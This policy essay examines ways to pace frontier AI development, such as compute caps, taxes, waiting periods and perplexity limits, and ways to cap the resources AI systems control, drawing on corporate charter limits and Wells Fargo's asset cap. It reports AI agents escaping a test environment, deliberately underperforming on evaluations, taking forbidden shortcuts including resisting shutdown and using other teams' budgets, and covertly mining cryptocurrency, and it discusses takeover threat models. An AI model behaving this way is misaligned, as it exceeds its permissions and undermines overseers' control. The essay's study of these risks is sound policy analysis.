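In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked when a government should limit an activity directly and when it should tax it. If officials knew exactly how companies would respond, either method could achieve the same result, but they usually don't know how much the activity is worth to the companies. A cap then fixes the quantity but may cost companies far more than officials expected, while a tax fixes the cost per unit but companies may use far more or far less than officials intended.

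Suppose officials expect a tax of $50 a unit to lead a company to use 50 units of compute. Compute turns out to be more valuable than they thought, and the company uses 70. The first of the extra 20 units is worth $70 and the last is worth $50, for a total of $1,200. A cap of 50 units would have prevented this extra use.

| Harm from each extra unit | Total harm from the extra 20 | Result of the tax, compared with the cap |
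|---|---|---|
| Always $50 | $1,000 | $200 better |
| Rises from $50 to $90 | $1,400 | $200 worse |

Weitzman's rule is to prefer a cap when the harm from each extra unit rises faster than the benefit falls, and a tax when it rises more slowly. Job losses from AI probably grow gradually as companies use more of it, which favors a tax. The danger rises sharply when a model goes from almost being able to help someone start a pandemic to being able to, which favors a cap. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* combines a cap and a tax for this reason.

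Harm rises steeply with capability, but the government would cap compute, which weakens the argument for a cap. If officials know only that the dangerous level lies somewhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations, the expected harm rises gradually across that range. A company just below the cap might be safe or already far past the dangerous level.

On the other hand, better algorithms make each operation more valuable to the company and more dangerous to everyone else. Under a fixed tax, the company would buy more compute just when officials wanted it to use less. The economist Robert Stavins showed in 1996 that this kind of link between value and harm favors a cap over a tax. This consideration seems more important for the worst risks, since a company that expects to build superintelligence first might pay almost any tax.

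### Permits that companies can trade

A government could also divide a fixed total of research compute into permits and let companies trade them. If one company would earn $5 million from an extra block of operations and another only $3 million, both gain when the second sells the first its permit for $4 million, and total compute stays the same. American power plants trade sulfur dioxide allowances this way.

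*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that tradable permits may not suit AI. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, but a computing operation at a leading AI company does not carry the same risk as one at a startup. Trading would move permits to the company that pays the most, which could be the one closest to building something dangerous.

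Older permit systems had other problems that trading alone wouldn't solve. Many owners of American tobacco quotas didn't farm, and India's Birla group held industrial licenses it didn't use, which may have kept out rivals. A rich AI company could buy permits to keep them from competitors. Permits that expire if unused would reduce this risk but encourage companies to run computations they didn't need.

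### Dividing up a company's chips

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes regulating how a company divides its compute while letting the total grow. For example, at least 70 percent would have to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent would have to go to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for developing new models. Requiring 100 percent to serve customers would amount to a pause.

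Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the results and most of the code produced with the compute set aside for safety research. A company that used this compute to improve its products would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The group would set aside about 5 percent of compute at first and raise the share once the publication rules worked. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, an early example of the information auditors need.

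If a company may use only a fixed share of its compute to develop models, the amount it may use grows with its total compute. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025, so a limit of 5 percent would cut that amount to a tenth. If its total compute then tripled every year, as the world's stock did in 2025, the amount for research and training would return to its old level in a little over two years. The limit also gives companies a reason to build more, because each added chip for developing models requires 19 others, 14 to serve customers and 5 for safety research. Members of OPEC+ face a similar incentive under the group's plan to set quotas as a percentage of capacity, though an AI company would have to find customers for most of its new chips.

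A company could also get outsiders to do its research. For example, a customer might use the company's models to produce training data and then sell the data back. The AI Futures Project proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and protecting whistleblowers who report violations.

Fixed shares provide most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, but the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is more valuable later. Its preferred long-term rule would cap risk directly, at perhaps a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by independent assessors. If three companies each ran that risk for 17 months, the combined chance would be about 40 percent (1 − 0.99⁵¹). The group acknowledges that this is enormously high by the standards of aviation, but in its example racing at full speed carries a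 75 percent chance of an AI takeover. Because a limit on risk depends on the assessors' judgement, companies could lobby them and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Both are harder under a rule based only on the number of chips.

### A wait before AI improves AI

The AI Futures Project also suggests making companies wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. Outsiders could then usually study a model before it helped build its successor. The rule would slow progress more at high levels of capability than at low ones, because AI would be doing more of the research.

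Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favors a much shorter wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes legislation to limit how fast AI can improve itself. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies.

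Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company also postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time the waiting periods would gain. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. That explanation is convincing, though the exact numbers depend on a speculative forecasting model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*,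 calls the 14-day offer inadequate. Even over six generations of AI models, it would add only 84 days of waiting.

Companies could reduce the effect further by releasing models more often in smaller steps, so that the newest one they may use is never far behind the latest. Similarly, a Maryland nursing home can add a few beds every two years without a certificate. Regulators would also have to decide when an old model has changed enough to count as a new one, for example if a company retrains a nine-month-old model a little every week. American regulators have argued for decades over a similar question about maintenance at power plants.

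### Limiting how well a model predicts text

OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on limits to capability itself. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes measuring this mainly by *perplexity*, which expresses pretraining loss in another form. For each piece of text, one takes the probability the model gave to what actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability)

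perplexity = e^loss

A model that always assigns a probability of one half to the right answer has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower is better for both. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These must be losses, since perplexity can't go below 1. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the probability its models typically assign to the right answer rose from 37 percent to at least 45 percent.

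Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would promise not to go past a given score until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. They would also check each other's safety claims. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI doesn't say what the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't.

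A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on compute because it doesn't loosen when pretraining becomes more efficient. But it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar perplexity scores. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Similarly, when certificate-of-need laws restricted hospital beds, hospitals spent more on equipment.

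In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studies models that anyone can download. He estimates that among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of downloadable models, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If that applied to the leading companies, which Ivanov warns it may not, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies under a cap would also put more effort into the later stages of development, so progress could slow by less than half.

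Kaplan made much the same point for Anthropic in December. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and published Anthropic's figures. But he argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete set of rules would have to make up for them. Mowshowitz adds that companies' losses are hard to compare because they divide text into pieces differently and train on different data.

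Tests of finished models would cover both stages. The AI Futures Project suggests an index that combines many tests, ideally including some secret ones. A company could train its model to do badly on purpose, as a fishing boat's owner can turn down an engine before an inspection. The group thinks auditors could catch this by briefly training the model on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. It thinks they could also use AI to search the company's research for signs of cheating.

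### Could the companies agree among themselves?

Any company is free to limit itself. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". An agreement between rivals would spread that burden, but competition law makes such agreements risky.

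In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn, without examining their effects, agreements to limit output. Good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Informal encouragement from officials doesn't protect companies either. Oil companies that bought up surplus gasoline in the 1930s said the government had known about the purchases and approved of them, but the Supreme Court ruled against the companies in 1940.

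Agreements to limit AI have a somewhat better chance of being allowed under European law. The BIDS judgment suggests that a shared limit on computing could be illegal whatever its purpose, but companies can still ask for an exemption. Around 2000 the European Commission exempted an agreement among washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, because it would save buyers electricity and reduce pollution. An agreement not to release AI models with a specific dangerous ability is similar, since companies could still compete on everything else. A cap on total computing would be harder to defend because it would limit how much each company can sell.

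The safest route to a cap is through the government. American companies can legally lobby together for a law that limits them all, and obeying that law doesn't violate competition law. The Defense Production Act also lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies, and it gives companies that follow these agreements a defense against antitrust claims. The government used this power for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

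### Incumbents, China and lost benefits

Critics fear that caps would protect today's leading companies from competition, as certificate-of-need laws can protect existing hospitals. This is a good argument against quotas based on past use, and against permits that the government gives to existing companies for free. It is much weaker against a single ceiling for everyone, which restrains only the largest companies and lets others catch up. But more companies would then have models near the dangerous level.

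A cap in one country might also help that country's rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warned that if careful developers don't build AI, authoritarian governments may control it. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the American companies stopped. It argues that China would also slow down, because Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal the best of them. If these estimates are right, the United States could risk a short slowdown and speed up again if its lead disappeared.

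A year may not be enough to make the risk very small. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China kept racing, he would resume research as slowly as competition with China allowed.

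Slower progress also harms people. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Most of these designs would let companies keep selling their existing models, and the AI Futures Project's shares would reserve most computing for that. But patients who need a treatment that only a stronger model could find would have to wait longer, and some would die before it arrived.

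## Limits on what a company, or an AI system, may own

Waiting periods and computing ceilings for AI companies would do little to stop an AI system from gathering money, accounts or computing power for itself, because the system could do so without training a new model. Governments have little experience of limiting what an AI system owns, but they have limited the holdings of another artificial owner, the business corporation. A corporation exists only because the law allows it to, and it can keep accumulating property long after its founders have died. In the nineteenth century, American states limited the size of most companies. In 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, limited the total assets of one bank, Wells Fargo.

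### Companies with a maximum size

In March 1811 New York began letting manufacturers form companies without a special act of the legislature. It limited each company's capital, the money its shareholders invest, to $100,000. The law covered only certain products, including cotton cloth, glass and iron. When New York added leather in 1817, it set the limit for leather makers at $60,000.

Massachusetts still wrote a separate charter for each company. In June 1811 it allowed a cotton and iron manufacturer in Dorchester to own up to $50,000 of real estate and $100,000 of other property, according to the charter published by the Maine State Legislature. A limit on property is harder to get around than a limit on capital, because a company with $100,000 of capital can borrow another $100,000 and own $200,000 of property. A limit on capital therefore works only alongside a limit on debt, which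 many states also imposed.

Justice Louis Brandeis listed dozens of these limits in his dissent in *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), available on Justia. Florida taxed chain stores more heavily than single shops, and taxed a chain even more if it had stores in more than one county. The Supreme Court struck down the extra charge for operating in multiple counties. Brandeis would have upheld it, partly because states had once restricted companies much more.

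Brandeis wrote that legislators had feared monopoly, the power of owners over workers, and a loss of opportunity for individuals. They also feared that companies, which can exist indefinitely, would absorb more and more property, as the church had once done with land. Brandeis described a sense of "some insidious menace inherent in large aggregations of capital."

The limits rose as businesses grew. New York's general maximum was $2 million in 1875 and $5 million in 1881. For ocean shipping companies, the state raised the maximum from $2 million in 1852 to $20 million in 1867, then lowered it to $4 million in 1875.

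### Holding companies and New Jersey

Owners can get around a limit on each company by forming several companies. States made this harder by generally barring one company from owning shares in another. Suppose every company may have at most $1 million of capital, and half of a company's shares are enough to control it. If companies can own each other's shares, a parent company can spend its $1 million on half of two others. Those two can each buy half of two more, and those four can each buy half of another two. The last eight companies have $8 million of capital in total. Whoever controls the parent controls them all, although no company exceeds the limit.

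Large businesses first tried the *trust*, in which the shareholders of competing companies handed their shares to the same trustees. New York's highest court ruled against the sugar trust in 1890. By then New Jersey had begun to let companies own shares in other companies, so the trusts could become New Jersey holding companies and still do all their business elsewhere. In 1904 the seven largest trusts, with combined capital of more than $2.5 billion, all had New Jersey charters.

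New Jersey earned fees and taxes from these charters, and other states began to compete for them. New York abolished its general maximum in 1890. Two years later its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, which would otherwise have incorporated in New Jersey. As Brandeis put it, "The race was one not of diligence, but of laxity." New Jersey banned holding companies in 1913, after Governor Woodrow Wilson called for stricter rules, but lost so much business to other states that it lifted the ban in 1917.

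Brandeis concluded that the large industrial states still thought the limits were worthwhile but dropped them because companies could avoid them by moving. The General Electric charter is good evidence for this. But Brandeis was a longtime critic of big business, and New York had been raising its limits well before New Jersey became a rival, probably because factories and steamships needed more capital. Competition between states therefore better explains why the limits disappeared than why they were raised earlier.

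### Wells Fargo's asset cap

On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in total assets, until it managed its risks better. Employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and further scandals had followed. The Fed's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) explains that the bank had put growth ahead of controlling its risks. The bank could still take deposits and make loans as long as its assets stayed within the limit.

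The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) averages the bank's assets over the current quarter and the one before. If the bank averaged $1.90 trillion in one quarter, it could average $2.00 trillion in the next, but would then have to go back to $1.90 trillion. According to the trade journalist Mattila, then chief executive Tim Sloan told investors that the averaging gave the bank some flexibility when its assets rose temporarily.

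The cap applied to consolidated assets, which include everything a company's subsidiaries own. So Wells Fargo couldn't make room by moving loans to another company in the group, the way the owners of a holding company could when each company had its own limit.

The bank also made room by pushing out $15 billion of deposits from financial institutions in early 2018, according to Risk.net's *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order*. Deposits fund a bank's assets, such as cash and loans, so turning them away shrinks the bank. American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* reports that the bank also sold its student loans, its asset management division and several other businesses, though its management said the cap was not the reason.

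The cap counted every dollar of assets equally, so Wells Fargo had a reason to hold assets that earned more per dollar. *How the Fed's asset cap changed Wells Fargo* describes a shift from cash to short-term loans backed by securities. Regulators calculate a bank's *risk-weighted* assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Their share of Wells Fargo's total assets rose from 64.6 to 65.8 percent in 2018, according to *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo*. Total assets fell by almost 3 percent that year, but risk-weighted assets fell by only about 1 percent. The substitution was small, and lower demand for cash may explain part of it.

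### The emergency loans of 2020

When the Covid-19 pandemic began, the US government paid banks to make emergency loans to small businesses. Wells Fargo calculated that it could make only $10 billion of these loans before reaching the cap. On 8 April 2020 the Federal Reserve (2020) agreed not to count loans made under two emergency programs toward the cap. In return, the bank had to give what it earned from those loans to the Treasury or to approved nonprofits that supported small businesses.

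The exception came late for many customers. *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* (Levitt, 2025) reports that the bank had arranged only about $120 million of loans when the first $349 billion of the main program ran out a few days later. But taking away the bank's earnings on the loans was a sensible condition, because it let the bank serve its customers without rewarding it for asking for an exception.

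### Seven years to release

To have the cap removed, the bank had to write plans for better oversight, get the Federal Reserve to accept them, carry them out, and pass a review by outside experts. Under the order, this review was expected by the end of September 2018, but the Federal Reserve (2025) did not remove the cap until June 2025.

The bank had many more problems than its executives expected. A manager at one branch found unopened bags of customers' deposits in a closet, and the bank had no adequate system to ensure that employees processed deposits quickly. It hired thousands of people to improve its controls. According to Levitt, the bank and the Fed also took months to agree on what it meant to "adopt and implement" a plan.

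Outsiders couldn't tell how close the bank was to having the cap lifted, because the Fed keeps bank supervision confidential. David Zaring, a law professor quoted by American Banker, called the process "problematically untransparent" and warned that regulators could accuse almost any bank of poor risk management. This is a reasonable objection to a cap that lasts until an official is satisfied. But a cap that could be lifted gave the bank a strong reason to fix its problems, which a permanent cap would not have done. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order in March, after a second outside review.

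### Why the cap held

Wells Fargo's assets barely changed between the end of 2017 and early 2025, while those of other large American banks grew by between 18.5 and 141.8 percent, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. Its deposits were about the same in March 2025 as six years earlier. Over the same period, deposits grew by 56 percent at JPMorgan Chase and 43 percent at Bank of America, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo*. In a research paper cited in InsuranceNewsNet's *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?*, Siddharth Vij and a co-author estimated that Wells Fargo lost 2.2 percent of all US bank deposits because of the cap.

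The most quoted estimate of what the cap cost Wells Fargo is $36 billion in missed profits. It assumes that the bank would otherwise have grown as fast as its main rivals, although its scandals might have slowed it anyway. The cap also didn't always hold the bank back. In late 2023, Sloan's successor, Charlie Scharf, said it was not a material limitation at that point because of weak loan demand and the trend in deposits (Bloomberg, *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*). But after the Fed lifted the cap, the bank's assets reached $2.15 trillion by the end of 2025, and in the last quarter of that year they grew faster than those of any other US global systemically important bank (*Wells Fargo posts fastest assets growth among US G-Sibs*).

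The cap was easy to check because it covered only Wells Fargo, which already reported its total assets to the Fed every quarter. Auditors examined the bank's accounts, and Fed supervisors followed its business year-round. The bank couldn't inflate its baseline because the Fed set it as of a date before the cap was announced. It also couldn't escape the cap by getting a charter in another state, as the trusts had done, because the Fed supervises bank holding companies wherever they incorporate.

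The public also had little reason to object to the cap. If Wells Fargo turned away a deposit, the customer could take it to another bank. In 2020, when small-business customers needed Wells Fargo in particular, the Fed loosened the cap within days.

### Why an AI system might gather resources

An AI system has no shareholders asking it to grow, so its reason for accumulating anything is less obvious. The usual explanation is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the example of a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of π. More computers would let it calculate more digits, and it would stop calculating if someone switched it off.

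Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2021. In a simple version, a system can go left, which leads to one outcome, or right, where it can choose among three. If its goal is equally likely to be any of the four outcomes, going right is best for three goals out of four. Money and computing power widen a system's choices in the same way, so having more of them is better for most goals.

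The argument's weak point is its assumption that all goals are equally likely. Developers train AI systems toward particular goals and can also train them to respect other people's property. Turner later criticized the paper because it analyzes optimal behavior, from which we may learn little about the systems people actually train.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that resources would help with most goals, that AI systems will therefore pursue resources, and that they will do so to a degree that could disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone defending the third claim would have to show that AI systems will almost entirely lack such scruples.

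Thorstad is right that the first claim doesn't prove the third, but he is less convincing when he uses a chatbot's answers as evidence. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumors to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused and gave good moral reasons. But a system that can explain why an action is wrong may still take a smaller forbidden shortcut to finish a task. A modest cap on an agent's holdings could be worth having even if only the second claim is true.

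### Agents that took what they weren't given

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether AI agents take such shortcuts. It gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut that was usually forbidden, such as using another team's budget, using a higher-priority account or resisting a shutdown. Each model did each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs.

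The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The figure slightly overstates disobedience, because about a fifth of the 86 runs used task versions whose rules allowed the shortcut.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, approved procedure works | 4 |
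| Forbidden, approved procedure blocked | 37 |
| Allowed and useful | 17 |
| Allowed but useless | 1 |

Agents mostly took the shortcut when it helped them finish the job. Telling them that the task was critically important made no difference. In 83 of the 86 cases, a review of the records supported the view that the agent was trying to complete its task, and in 69 of those it had opened the relevant rules first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent planning against the user. A cap would have to deal with both agents that borrow another team's budget to finish a job and agents that build up a fortune, though the two are very different.

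It is also unclear whether more training makes this behavior more common. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, the same 76 prompts at each stage of its training and counted the answers that contained reasoning in favor of things like avoiding shutdown, copying itself or deceiving people. Such reasoning appeared in 25 percent of answers before the stage that preceded reinforcement learning, 46 percent early in reinforcement learning, and 12 percent by the end.

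The decline is evidence against the prediction that reinforcement learning steadily makes a model seek more power. But the result comes from one family of models and covers only what the model wrote. Near the peak, the two AI systems that graded the answers agreed on only 55 percent of them, so the size of the early rise is particularly uncertain.

At least one case has occurred outside such tests. At the end of 2025, researchers connected with the Chinese company Alibaba described an agent called ROME that used some of its training hardware to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. *Institutional AI* cites a review that found no clear case of fully intentional power-seeking, and suggests that current systems are probably not sophisticated enough for it. That may be true, but the review would probably also have found none if the theory were wrong.

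### Money, copies and running time

A cap on an AI system's holdings could count several things:

| What the cap counts | How a system could grow anyway | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Money in its accounts | Spend the money as fast as it arrives | Banks and payment companies |
| Money spent each month | Trade services directly for computing power | Banks, payment companies and sellers |
| Chips rented on one cloud account | Open accounts with other providers | Each cloud provider, for its own customers |
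| Copies running at once | Run each copy on faster chips | Cloud providers, if they can recognize the model |
| Running time | Switch to a faster or more efficient model | The same |

A limit on savings would not constrain an AI agent that spends everything it earns. Suppose an agent earns $3,000 a day and spends it all on renting chips at $2.50 an hour each. It can run 50 chips around the clock and spend more than $1 million a year, yet its balance never exceeds $3,000. Capping Wells Fargo's assets worked because a bank's business consists largely of the assets it holds. For an AI agent, spending would usually be a more informative quantity to limit.

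The number of copies and how long they run come closer to measuring how much work a system can do. A hundred copies that run for a day use 2,400 copy-hours, as does one copy that runs for a hundred days. But if new chips make the model three times as fast, the same 2,400 copy-hours produce three times as much work. A limit on total computing would avoid this problem, though better algorithms would still allow more work within the limit.

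### Whose holdings are they?

Today's AI systems legally own nothing. Almost every American state has adopted rules under which a contract made by an automated program binds the person or company using it. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that an AI system can't be the author of a copyrighted work, partly because copyright law is written for authors who can own property.

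AI systems own nothing, so a cap on what they own would have no effect. A useful cap would apply to what a system controls. Suppose a company gives an agent access to a $5 million account and lets it spend up to $20,000 a month without approval. The agent controls only the $20,000 a month, although it has access to the whole account. The monthly amount is the best figure to cap, provided that a manager properly reviews requests for larger payments, since approving 500 requests a day without reading them would add little protection.

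Such a rule is harder to apply when no operator is visible. Whoever holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it, and the public record of payments doesn't show whether a person or a program is using the key. A human helper could also open a bank account and follow an AI system's instructions.

Company law may offer another way around the rule. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could form a limited liability company, write an agreement that commits it to follow an AI system's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no members. The system would control the company's property without owning it. Critics reply that many states dissolve a company that has had no members for some time, often 90 days. But the founder could stay on as a member and never interfere. As with New Jersey's holding companies, one permissive state could be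 enough to make the arrangement available.

### One agent or a thousand

The Fed could add up Wells Fargo's assets because it knew which subsidiaries belonged to the bank. With AI systems, a regulator would first have to decide what counts as one holder. A cap of $1,000 for each running copy would let a thousand copies hold $1 million between them. If the regulator treated all copies of a model as one holder, it would add together the holdings of agents working for millions of unrelated customers.

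Counting by operator avoids both problems, and it would work well for most agents today. But it turns the rule into a limit on people and companies, and it fails in the case that matters most here, when a system runs without an operator. The regulator could also group copies that work together, as competition authorities group companies under common control. Shared accounts and messages would be good evidence that copies work together. But two copies of the same model might coordinate without messages, because they would reason in much the same way.

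Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed giving AI systems IDs, so that a business could see which system it is dealing with and who is responsible for it. A cloud provider could then check how much computing power an agent already rented elsewhere, if providers shared their records. IDs would work best for agents with honest operators. An agent that posed as a human customer would need no ID, so sellers would have to check their human customers too, who would lose some privacy.

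### The case for letting AI systems own property

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think a ban on AI ownership could make people less safe. In their 2024 article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they consider future AI systems that have their own goals and can plan strategically. If such a system has no rights, people can switch it off or retrain it at will, so it has nothing to lose by attacking first. People who understand this have a reason to attack before it does. Salib and Goldstein would give these systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, whether or not the systems are conscious.

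Some made-up payoffs show the reasoning:

| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides stay peaceful | 2 each | 4 each |
| Only one side attacks | 3 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 3 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Both sides attack | 1 each | 1 each |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1. With trade, a side that expects peace does better by staying peaceful, which gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3. Trade requires contracts that courts will enforce, and a promise of payment is worth little to an AI system that can't keep the money. Owning property also gives the system something to lose, and courts could make it pay for harm it caused.

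Trade makes peace possible in this example but doesn't guarantee it, since a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Peace also requires the benefits of trade to stay larger than those of conquest. If an AI system became strong enough to gain 5 from a surprise attack, its property rights would no longer keep the peace, and it might have used those rights to become that strong.

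Another reason opponents worry about accumulation is that an AI system need not die, retire or divide its wealth among heirs. If it invests $1 million at 5 percent a year above inflation and spends nothing, it will have about $130 million in today's money after a century. If the economy grows by 3 percent a year over that time, the system's wealth will have risen almost sevenfold relative to the economy. Nineteenth-century legislators had the same fear about companies with perpetual life. A rich AI system could also pay for lobbying.

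Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised a more immediate objection in 2017. A company could shield itself from liability by making an AI system with legal rights responsible for a risky business and giving it too little money to pay for any damage. This is a strong argument against giving rights to today's AI systems, because most have an operator whom a court can hold responsible. Salib and Goldstein's argument applies mainly to systems that people can no longer reliably control.

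A legislature could let AI systems own property up to a limit, as early charters did for companies. The limit would slow accumulation but also weaken the incentive to stay peaceful, because a system that had reached it would gain little from another contract unless it could spend the money. To preserve that incentive, the law would have to let systems spend money, which they could also use to rent more computing power.

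Some American lawmakers want to rule out AI ownership. Utah passed a law in 2024 that bars its courts and agencies from recognizing an AI system as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would prohibit AI systems from owning property and assign anything they manage to the people or organizations responsible for them. The Ohio bill would clarify who is responsible for the assets an AI system manages, but it would not limit how much a system may control.
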